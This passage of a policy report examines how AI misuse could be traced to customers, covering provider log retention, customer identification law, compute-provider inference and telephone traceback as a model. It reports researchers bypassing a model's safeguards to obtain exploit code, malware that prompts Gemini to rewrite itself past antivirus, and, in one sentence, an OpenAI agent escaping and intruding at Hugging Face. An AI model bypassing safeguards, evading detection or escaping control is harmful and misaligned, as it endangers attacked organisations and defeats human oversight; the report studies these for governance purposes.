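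Approved customers can keep their content out of these logs under contract options called Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention. Zero Data Retention also stops two of the main API services from storing responses for later use. OpenAI still keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse. In return for these options, customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

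Zero retention does not make the customer anonymous. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as a separate category from content, so it should still know who the customer is and how much they used the service. But it couldn't search for the words of a scam email. Chocron and colleagues' proposal that providers search their logs for a planted marker would have the same problem.

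The main rules in late 2026 were as follows.

| Service | Content kept by default | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | All prompts and responses | At least 30 days |
| Fable on Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's closed models on Amazon Bedrock | Traffic that safety software flags | Up to 30 days |
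| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts only | Up to 90 days |
| Fable, Mythos and recent OpenAI models on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

These periods are short for tracing fraud. If a victim takes five weeks to notice and report it, most of them will probably have ended. The FCC has suggested that carriers keep customer records for far longer, four years, though those records cover customers' identities and not what anyone said.

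The periods also change. Google's current limit for its "Advanced AI" models is 30 days, down from the 60 days that Ansari found in its documentation in May 2026. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default from the 90-day logging for ordinary Google models.

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule with Fable 5 in June 2026, and applied it even to business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can't be seen in a single request. Someone may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. An espionage campaign may look like a series of ordinary programming jobs. By default Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in cases such as an automated flag, and the system records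 each time they do.

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept. OpenAI responded first. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage encrypted with the customer's keys. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the risk. OpenAI's staff don't see the text unless the customer chooses to share it.

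In September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic planned to phase the system in from the autumn, and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the system was ready.

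Under such systems, the customer holds the evidence needed for tracing. That should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to find the thief and can read its own records. It works badly if the customer is misusing the model. Automated checks would still give OpenAI and Anthropic some protection, but an outside investigator who wanted the text would have to ask the suspect for it. How well tracing works therefore depends heavily on which customers the providers accept for these arrangements.

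OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, and then keep and review content that its software flags, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, which an honest customer would expect, but the notice would also give a customer who is misusing the model time to stop.

### When someone else sells the model

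A model developer may know much less about a customer who comes through a cloud company. One example is AWS's handling of Fable 5, which changed within a few months. When the model launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. For every earlier model on Bedrock, that data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

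By November, AWS had stopped sharing the content of Fable prompts and responses with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps that content for up to 30 days and reviews it itself where Anthropic requires a human review. For older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, Bedrock stores no prompts for review. An investigator tracing a Fable request made through Bedrock would therefore have to go to AWS, and for an Opus 4.8 request there might be no stored prompts to search.

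This also weakens Anthropic's case for retention. Anthropic wants to compare requests across accounts because capable abusers split their work among several. If an abuser has one account with Anthropic and another with AWS, neither company has both sets of prompts, so they would have to exchange warnings to see the pattern.

Google's arrangement is less clear. Google tells customers that they must enable the sharing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software examines the data where Google stores it, and Google says that model developers run automated tools on the logs. But it isn't obvious which of the two companies an outsider should ask.

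A developer can learn who a cloud customer is without seeing the customer's prompts. When Google sold the older Claude 3 models, customers had to submit a request form with their Google account and project ID. Google passed the relevant details to Anthropic, which reviewed the request, according to a reply on Google's forum, *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*. Telephone carriers have nothing quite like this; the nearest equivalent would be an intermediate carrier that approved each of its suppliers' callers by name.

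Apps create a different gap because an app company normally sends its users' requests under its own API key, so the model developer's log identifies only the app company. Only the app company knows which user typed the request, if it keeps a record. OpenAI acknowledges that it may be less able to see directly who the user is and what a request is for when developers reach its models through third-party platforms. It avoids the problem for its most dangerous models by banning the use of Daybreak in products for outsiders, but it couldn't do that for ordinary models without giving up much of its business.

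### What a compute provider can infer

A cloud company that hosts a model, as AWS does with Fable, can log prompts much as a model provider can. A company that only rents out machines has to infer what a customer is doing from outside the workload. It knows which chips the customer used, how many, for how long and in which data centre.

A provider can roughly estimate the size of a job from the number of chips rented, their speed and the length of the rental. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, for 30 days. If the chips run at 40% of full speed on average, they perform about 10^24 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about ten times as many. The 40% is a guess, and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two if it is wrong, but the provider could still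 tell a small experiment from one of the largest training runs.

Network traffic is another clue to whether a customer is training a model or running one. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, usually for days or weeks. A finished model that serves the public receives many small requests from outside, and is often busier by day than at night. This sort of information led Heim and colleagues to think that a provider could probably tell training from use.

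This information reveals very little about a customer's purpose. A customer adapting a small model to write scam emails could rent the same chips for the same number of hours as one adapting it to answer questions about parcel deliveries. The compute provider also can't identify the people who use a model that its customer runs for others, and it can monitor only its own machines. Ansari cites research suggesting that many small deployments can together use as much computing power as a large concentrated one, so a customer who divides work among several clouds could look unimportant to all of them.

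Confidential services hide even more from the cloud company because they lock it out of the customer's data. Ansari reports that Google sells them for rented machines, but none of the four vendors in the study offers them through the interface for its AI models. A compute provider can still count the chips and hours a confidential customer uses, but it can't inspect the job if somebody complains.

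According to Ansari, cloud logs generally show the region where a request arrived and where the company sent it, but they don't prove which physical chip processed it. None of the four vendors measures the energy that individual requests use. So a regulator that wanted evidence of either kind would have to ask for new equipment or new reporting, not just access to existing logs.

### The suspension of Fable 5

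In June 2026 the US government set Anthropic a harder test than any telephone regulator has set a carrier. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

After learning of the report, the government placed export controls on both models on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The ban would also have covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

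The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government argued mainly about the safeguards. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration. If these results are right, barring foreigners from Fable would have provided very little protection, at least against this technique. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

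It also trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but stopped harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again; Bove puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, 19 days after the order.

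Anthropic had started checking identity documents two months earlier, but its rules suggest why the checks helped little. It checked only some users and accepted driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. When it verified a business, it checked the company and one representative, not every employee who might use the model. Many other users came through AWS, Google or Microsoft. To comply selectively, Anthropic would have had to collect new documents from a huge number of people, many of whom it had no direct contact with, and block them all in the meantime.

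The episode is good evidence that Anthropic did not already have a usable record of its users' nationality, but much weaker evidence about identity checks in general. Tracing a fraud doesn't normally require the offender's nationality, and phone carriers don't have to know their callers' citizenship. A provider that had several months could also ask for documents before granting access, as banks do. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards, not because Anthropic had found a way to check passports, so nobody learned how long passport checks would have taken to set up.

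The return of Mythos is perhaps more informative. Within two weeks, the government and Anthropic agreed on a list of American organisations and restored their access. Approving named organisations was manageable, but nobody tried to sort the general public. A provider that hasn't collected a fact about its customers in advance may have to serve all of them or none, and in June this left every lawful user of Fable without access.

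### How much weight the feasibility study can bear

Ansari's study is the most systematic assessment of what providers can already do. It rates fifteen of its twenty methods as "currently deployable", including account identification and request tracing. The label means that at least one major provider sells the basic technology, whether or not it would survive a determined attempt to defeat it.

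The ratings rely on published research and on company documents that Ansari saved on 22 May 2026, three weeks before the Fable order. They therefore show what providers offer, not how often a log has led to the right person. Ansari rated all twenty methods, and a second person independently rated seven of them. The two agreed exactly on five and were one step apart on the other two, which is reassuring, though seven is a small sample.

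The study also rates an off switch and limits on where a provider serves a model as deployable. In June, Anthropic showed that it could switch a model off for everyone. Location limits didn't help it, because a Canadian engineer working in Ohio would pass a location check despite being a foreign national.

Ansari's results are more pessimistic because they take into account who might try to defeat each method. Ansari considers four kinds of adversary (the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the end user, and someone who modifies it), each at three levels of ability. Account identification and tracing are relevant to six of the twelve combinations. Ansari judges them adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two.

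None of the twenty methods is adequate against a company that deploys a model and has the resources of a state. Ansari finds that the favourable ratings hold only when the deploying company cooperates and the user has low or medium ability. Telephone traceback also depends on cooperation.

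## What does the law require of AI and compute providers?

No general American law requires cloud companies or model providers to identify their customers, whereas telephone carriers have a standing duty to know their callers. Sanctions and export controls do give companies a reason to screen customers, because they forbid dealings with certain people. In June 2026 the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5. The Commerce Department came closest to creating a general identification duty in January 2024, when it proposed identity checks for the foreign customers of cloud companies, but it doesn't appear to have finalized the rule.

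### A rule against foreign hackers

The proposal goes back to Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The order concerns "infrastructure as a service", which means rented servers on which customers can run software they choose. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, and then moving on and destroying the evidence before investigators could get records through legal process. Foreign resellers made the hackers even harder to find. O'Brien (2021), the national security adviser at the time, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

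The order gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to propose rules. Providers would have to verify each foreign customer's identity and record their name, address, national identification number and means of payment, as well as the IP address and time of each visit. Commerce asked for ideas in September 2021 and received 21 comments. The original order doesn't mention AI, but President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told Commerce to cover foreign resellers and large training runs as well. Commerce published its proposal after that, about two and a half years past the deadline.

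### The argument for checking people who rent computers

Egan and Heim published the most developed case for such checks the same year. They argued that most developers had to rent computing power because the amount used to train a leading model had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, much faster than chips had become cheaper. The largest cloud providers were American, and a rule for a few of them would reach many of the developers that governments worried about.

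Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds because renting out chips allows more control than selling them. Once a chip has left the country, the United States can't take it back or control what its owner does with it. A cloud company can cut a customer off at any time, and its billing records show who the biggest users are. Egan and Heim also thought a ban would cost American companies business and encourage China to rely on its own chips.

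Egan and Heim's threshold would be a total number of operations. Regulators could lower it as developers learned to train good models with less computing, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models. Providers would keep a running total for each customer and send warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the KYC checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because most customers use either far less computing than a leading model needs or at least as much as it needs.

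Above the threshold, a provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of everyone who ultimately owned or controlled the customer. It would ask what the computing was for, watch for use that didn't fit the answer, and keep records of the customers it served and those it refused. It would also report any customer that matched a government high-risk profile, such as a company on a sanctions list or one that wanted far more computing than today's leading models need.

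A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could make spot checks, fine companies, and order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer who broke the rules. Egan and Heim emphasize fines because of what happened in banking. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive.

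*Governing Through the Cloud*, a later paper by Heim, Fist and colleagues, gives compute providers a wider role as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would protect the systems they host, keep records, verify customers' activities, and enforce the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and treats KYC checks as one of eleven mechanisms for halting training runs above an agreed size. It separates these checks from later audits of logs and supply chains, arguing that enforcement without verification encourages secret evasion.

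This is a good argument for watching the largest training runs, but not for tracing fraud. Egan and Heim did suggest combining their scheme with the 2021 order, so that every customer would get a light check and only the largest would get a full one.

### What Commerce proposed

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require every US infrastructure provider to have a written customer identification programme, but only for foreign customers. The proposal comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls.

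A provider would collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses from all new customers. It would have to verify the identity only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a person who owns at least 25% of a customer or has substantial control over it. Each provider could choose its own verification method, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

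Commerce dropped the national identification number listed in the 2021 order because it considered checking the number unduly burdensome and unnecessary. By contrast, the FCC suggested in April 2026 that telephone carriers collect a government-issued number from every customer.

Verifying only foreign customers has two weaknesses. An American fraudster would face no identity check, and a foreign hacker who convincingly claims to be American would skip the step most likely to expose the lie. Commerce seems to have seen the second one, since it asked the public whether the basic details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

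The rule would mostly not apply to model providers either. A person who sends requests to ChatGPT or Claude can't run their own software on the company's servers, so ordinary use of a model probably falls outside the definition of infrastructure. The rule would cover someone who rents a server and runs an open-weight model on it, even for a small job.

The proposal is stronger on resellers. It would treat American resellers as providers with the same duties, though they could adopt the programme of the company whose service they resell. A provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had a programme that met the same standard. If evidence showed that the reseller had failed to carry out its programme, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This resembles telephone carriers' duty to know their upstream provider, but the consequence is firmer.

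The Commerce Department's proposal would require a provider to report, within 15 days, any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer, describe how the customer protects the finished model from theft, and estimate the training run's number of operations, start and end dates, and chip type. Commerce left the technical threshold for a later notice. A provider couldn't avoid the duty by ignoring signs of such a deal, because the proposal defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable.

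**Exemptions.** Commerce could exempt a provider that ran a good enough programme for detecting and deterring abuse. It would consider whether the provider helped police with technical evidence and had joined a consortium to share data on suspicious activity. This would reward companies for cooperating with investigators, which the identity checks alone would not do. Some commenters in 2021 wanted no exemptions because they thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose.

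### What people said about it

Many of the 2021 comments supported keeping records across a wide range of services, and commenters generally favoured verifying all new customers, not just foreign ones. They also told Commerce that providers collected little data and no uniform set of it, though companies normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

Others thought the checks would do little because skilled attackers would get around them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, made a similar objection in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It agreed with the goal but thought flaws in the measures would make them ineffective. The objection is probably right about capable state hackers but less convincing about ordinary criminals, who make mistakes.

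Most of the 2021 commenters worried about cost. Commerce later estimated the total at between about $270,000 and $172 million a year, a range too wide to be of much use. It assumed 25 affected companies for the low figure and 1,837 for the high one, because it didn't know how many firms resell cloud services. It allowed 20 minutes for each check, or about $39 in staff time, and assumed that a company would have at most 1,000 new accounts a year to check, which seems very low for the largest cloud providers. At the same rate, a company with a million such accounts would spend $39 million a year, although automated checks should cost much less. Commerce couldn't quantify the benefits.

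Some commenters feared losing foreign customers, mainly because another part of the order lets Commerce restrict accounts from a particular country or for particular foreign persons. Customers who feared such a ban might move to a company outside the United States. Egan and Heim accept that acting alone could push customers towards countries with looser rules. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a sensible compromise of going ahead with customer identification but delaying the monitoring of AI models until allies adopt matching rules.

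The privacy objection concerns government as well as companies. The law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that the 2021 order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track internet users. Commenters asked how the checks would fit with European and Californian data-protection law. Commerce answered that its proposal was consistent with these laws because they either didn't protect the information or had an exception that applied. The proposal would also have restricted the records to employees who needed them.

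The cloud industry made a narrower request about training runs. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. Lingo Telecom similarly relied on a customer's assurances before the fake Biden calls. The risk is smaller with training runs, at least when a customer certifies the size of a job, because a cloud company can check the size against its own records.

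Comments on Commerce's proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs and the duties concerning foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still require checks on foreign customers. The March 2025 version of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted. Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule by the end of 2026.

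### Customer checks through chip exports

Since then, KYC has entered American AI law mostly through chip export rules. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must describe the KYC procedures the buyer will use to keep military and blacklisted users from reaching the chips remotely. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must also list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

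The exporter thus relays what a data centre says about customers the exporter has never met. Commerce says it will routinely check that relevant parts of the application are accurate, but the people best placed to check the users work abroad for the buyer.

A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping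 chips.

A data centre operator can't tell whether it needs a licence unless it knows who ultimately owns its customers. The rule should therefore lead operators to check large corporate customers more carefully, even if it doesn't prescribe any checks, but it will do little to identify a fraudster who rents one machine for a weekend.

A July 2023 bill in Congress would have banned helping anyone in China or Macau use controlled chips through the cloud. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would instead let the Commerce Department apply export controls to the remote use of chips as well as their shipment. The bill does not itself require cloud companies to identify their customers. Commerce could use the new power to impose that requirement, or it could ban certain users and leave cloud companies to work out who they are.

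California nearly adopted a broader duty. The bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train one of the most powerful models, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, the AI safety law he signed a year later, does not require companies to identify their customers.

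### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act regulates models and their developers much more than the developers' customers. Developers must document their general-purpose models. Those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require model providers or cloud companies to verify who their users are. Its voluntary code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something similar with their security models.

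China has gone much further. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires people to give their real identity when they sign up for internet access, a phone number, or a messaging or posting service. It also requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to authenticate users through a phone number, an identity card number or a similar method. Since August 2023, a company that finds a user breaking the law with a public generative AI service must also take steps such as warning or suspending the user, keep a record, and report the matter to the authorities.

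Chinese law therefore requires the identification, record-keeping and response that a tracing system needs. Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity documents, so a number is much better evidence of who a customer is than an email address is in the United States. But the same records let the police find people who have criticised the government, and a democracy that copied the system would have to decide who could search them and for what purpose. Chinese law also can't bind an American provider whose customer hides that they are in China.

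### What American law still lacks

If Commerce had adopted its whole proposal, an investigator who knew which server an attack came from could have asked the provider for the customer's verified name, at least if the customer was foreign. Telephone traceback also depends on several things that American law doesn't supply for AI.

No agency has chosen an equivalent of the Industry Traceback Group for AI. The consortium in the 2024 proposal might have grown into such a body, but membership would have been voluntary, and members would have looked for suspicious patterns rather than traced specific incidents to customers.

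AI companies also have no deadline for answering questions about who sent a request, while telephone companies have 24 hours to answer a traceback request. The proposal would have given providers 15 days to answer Commerce's follow-up questions about a training run and 10 days to hand over a foreign reseller's identification programme, but neither deadline covered questions about who sent a request. If each company took 15 days to answer, a trace through two resellers would use up the 30 days for which several AI providers keep prompts.

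Sharing information also carries legal risks. A customer might sue a company that shared their details, and competitors that exchange lists of suspicious customers could violate antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend similar guidance for compute providers. They also mention a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

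The 2021 order gave the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security 240 days to recommend ways to increase information sharing, including any liability protection that companies needed beyond existing law. The order names the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act as the existing law. Congress wrote that Act for the technical signs of a cyberattack, so it is poorly suited to sharing the name and card number of someone running a romance scam.

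No regulator can cut off an AI or compute provider for refusing to help. Under the proposal, Commerce could have sought civil or criminal penalties against a provider. It could also have restricted foreign customers, but providers would have had 180 days to act under the draft text, or 30 according to its preamble. An American provider that ignored every request could have kept operating unless the penalties put it out of business. To give a regulator the FCC's power to disconnect a company, Congress would have to create a register like the Robocall Mitigation Database and require other companies, such as the cloud company that hosts the provider's models, to stop serving anyone removed from it.

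## How fast can misuse be traced to its source?

The telephone industry takes about three days on average to trace an illegal call, and sometimes only a few hours. An AI provider can look up an account in its own records much faster, probably within minutes. But someone first has to work out which provider to ask, and a scam message or a piece of malware rarely contains any clue to which one it was.

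### How telephone tracing sped up

In 2018 the Industry Traceback Group (ITG) traced about 20 calls a month. It introduced its online portal at the start of 2019, and the average that year rose to about 110 a month. According to the ITG's *2019 Progress Report* (2020), traces that had taken weeks now took days, and sometimes hours.

The average time for a trace fell by more than half in 2020, to about four days, with each hop taking less than a day. The Industry Traceback Group's *Combatting Illegal Robocalls* (2021) quotes the FCC on a trace that took less than 24 hours and would once have needed at least four subpoenas and two to three months. The group's later page for carriers, *For Providers*, gives averages of about three days for a trace and under 12 hours for a hop. Many carriers answer within 30 minutes, and some have software that answers within seconds.

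Partial answers can also be useful. In *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, the head of the ITG told a House subcommittee about an anonymous threat made in May 2025 to a rural high school in West Virginia. The state police didn't know which telephone company to contact, so the ITG traced the call and within hours found the originating provider and the calling number. The police then established that the call wasn't local, which helped them clear the school and send the students home.

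These times come from the ITG, which has an interest in showing that tracing works. Average completion times also exclude traces that were never completed.

### What the yearly figures show

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) gave the FCC fairly detailed figures for 2023 and 2024. The earlier figures in this table come from the group's reports, including *ITG 2022 Year in Review* (2023), and from a document the FCC published.

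| Year | Robocall traces | Average hops | Companies that ignored three or more requests | Completed traces that ended with the caller warned or cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 1,300 | 4.6 | – | – |
| 2020 | Over 2,500 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | – | 6.1 | – | Nearly 70% |
| 2023 | 3,737 | 5.9 | 94 | 84% |
| 2024 | 3,606 | 4.9 | 77 | 69% |

The drop from 84% to 69% may mean only that 2023 was an unusually good year, since the 2022 figure was also close to 70%. Hacked customers may also explain part of the drop. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, the originating provider reported that someone had broken into its customer's system or account to make the calls.

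The share of identified companies that repeatedly ignored requests fell slightly, from 13% in 2023 to 11% in 2024. This figure leaves out companies that ignored only one or two requests, and it doesn't account for how many customers each company has.

Call paths also got shorter, which should make tracing faster, probably partly because fewer traces now lead abroad. In the Industry Traceback Group's *ITG by the Numbers* (2022), calls from outside the United States averaged 5.9 hops and domestic calls 4.7. According to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, about half of traces ended abroad in 2020, but fewer than 10% did in 2025. TransNexus, which sells telecom software, notes that providers report their own country. Some companies counted as American may therefore be foreign ones with an American address.

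All these figures describe calls that the ITG chose to trace. According to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), the ITG takes a case only if the information comes from a credible source, its staff think the calls are fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case is worth its limited resources. Possible cases come from carriers, call-blocking apps, the police, and companies that scammers impersonate.

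The ITG also traces scam calls made by a live person. It traced 1,408 in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. These calls resemble the AI cases more than mass robocalls do, because the caller may contact only a few chosen victims and leave no large pattern for software to detect.

### Why some traces never finish

A traceback with five hops needs five companies to answer one after another. If each uses its full 24 hours, the trace takes five days, not counting nights and weekends. If four answer in 30 minutes each and the fifth takes a day, the trace takes 26 hours, so the slowest company affects the total time far more than a typical one.

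The chance of completing a trace also falls with every hop. If each company answers with probability *p*, independently of the others, a trace through *n* companies finishes with probability *p*ⁿ. With a 95% response rate and five companies, that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Completion would rise to 95% if the response rate were 99%, or to 86% if the response rate stayed the same but the path had only three companies.

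Real companies don't answer independently of one another. TransNexus' *Industry Traceback Group analyzes robocall tracebacks* summarises the group's study of how quickly companies responded to its traceback requests. Companies far upstream answered more slowly than those near the person called. When a trace ended at a company that didn't answer, the companies that did answer were also slower than usual. This suggests that unhelpful companies tend to appear on the same routes.

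Suppose 90% of calls pass only through companies that always answer, and the other 10% pass through five companies that each answer half the time. The average response rate is 95%, and about 90% of all traces finish, compared with 77% if every call passed through five companies that each answered 95% of the time. But only about 3% of traces finish on the routes through the companies that answer half the time. A good overall completion rate can therefore hide a group of callers whom tracing almost never reaches, and a determined scammer would want to be in that group.

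The SK Teleco case shows how long a trace can stall. In January and February 2025, people received recorded calls, supposedly from Walmart, about a $919.45 order for a PlayStation. The ITG identified SK Teleco as the originating provider of several of these calls. Between 31 March and 11 April, SK Teleco then failed to answer requests about 16 calls, according to the FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026).

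The FCC sent SK Teleco a formal notice on 2 December 2025. The company replied the next day, and later blamed a spam filter. It also told the FCC that it had completed its answers or was completing them, but the ITG confirmed in March 2026 that it had not completed them. The FCC removed SK Teleco from the Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD) on 12 June 2026, 14 months after the last of the ignored requests. SK Teleco never identified the customers behind the 16 calls.

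The case may not be exceptional. Tom Walker, a former fraud investigator for AT&T and T-Mobile, found 49 companies that had each received more than five traceback requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and ignored at least 85% of them. The FCC had removed 31 of the companies, after an average of two years, and the other 18 were still registered. Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics* reports the analysis and is openly hostile to the FCC, but Walker's numbers come from published traceback data.

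A company in the middle of the chain can still stop calls from passing through its network before anyone identifies the caller. Within 24 hours of the first traceback request, Voxbeam, a carrier that brought foreign calls into the United States, blocked the company sending it scam traffic. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* reports that the FCC cut the proposed fine by 20% for this quick response.

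### How long AI investigations take

An AI investigation has four parts that can take very different amounts of time: noticing the misuse, finding the account, identifying the person, and acting. The telephone averages count time only from when the ITG has a suspicious call, so they leave out the time before anyone reported it. They are comparable only to the later parts of an AI investigation.

AI providers can act very quickly when software detects the misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, so software must handle most of the work. But Anthropic can ban an account without knowing who the user is, and the total doesn't show how long each account had been active before the ban.

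Larger investigations take longer. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and warned targeted organisations. In November it disclosed the campaign, reporting about 30 targets and a few successful break-ins. It attributed the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but named no individual.

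Ten days is quick for an espionage investigation but slow compared with the attack, because Claude was doing most of the hacking and at times made several requests a second. Anthropic banned accounts during the investigation, which was sensible for the same reason that Voxbeam's early block was. Anthropic could attribute the attack to a state-sponsored group later.

Microsoft took about seven months to trace misuse of its Azure OpenAI service to named people. In July 2024 it found that someone was using stolen API keys to make banned content through the service. That December it sued ten unknown people in a Virginia federal court, which let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it accused of developing the tools the group used. The keys alone would have led to the customers they were stolen from,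 so Microsoft needed evidence from outside its usage logs to identify the thieves.

One of Google's investigations began in early June 2025, when its researchers found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental piece of malware that prompted Gemini, Google's AI model, to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. The malware had to carry an API key to contact Gemini. Google reported in November that it had disabled the accounts and other resources connected with the malware, but it didn't say when it had done so or name an author.

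An outsider can also start the inquiry. The lone operator who broke into Mexican government bodies began in December 2025 and continued for about a month. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, then found the attacker's conversations with Claude. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, but only after the theft. When the story became public in February 2026, nobody had publicly identified the attacker, even though the investigators had the unusual advantage of being able to read the prompts.

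In OpenAI's main case of 2026, the intruder at Hugging Face was OpenAI's own escaped agent, so there was no human attacker to find. Searching OpenAI's logs faster would not have helped Hugging Face while it didn't know to ask OpenAI.

Published investigations fairly consistently show that providers can close accounts within days of noticing a problem but take months to name a person, if they ever do. Providers choose which investigations to publish, and probably prefer the successful ones. Telephone traceback has a similar weakness, since warning or disconnecting a customer doesn't establish who was behind the calls. It is better at tracing a victim's report to a company that has the customer's details.

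### Matching a message to a provider

The main difference is the victim's evidence. A call leaves a record with every company that carried it, and those records show roughly the same time and the same number dialled, so an investigator who knows only the victim's number and the time of the call can start at once. The records also don't depend on the caller's honesty, since each carrier needs them for billing and for its dealings with other carriers.

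A scam email leaves routing records too, but they show which mail servers handled the email, not which model wrote it. The sender may have copied the text out of ChatGPT, changed a few words and sent it from an ordinary account a week later. Nothing in the email then connects it to OpenAI. Most malware written with a model's help also contains nothing that connects it to the model's provider. PROMPTFLUX was an exception because it contacted the model while running.

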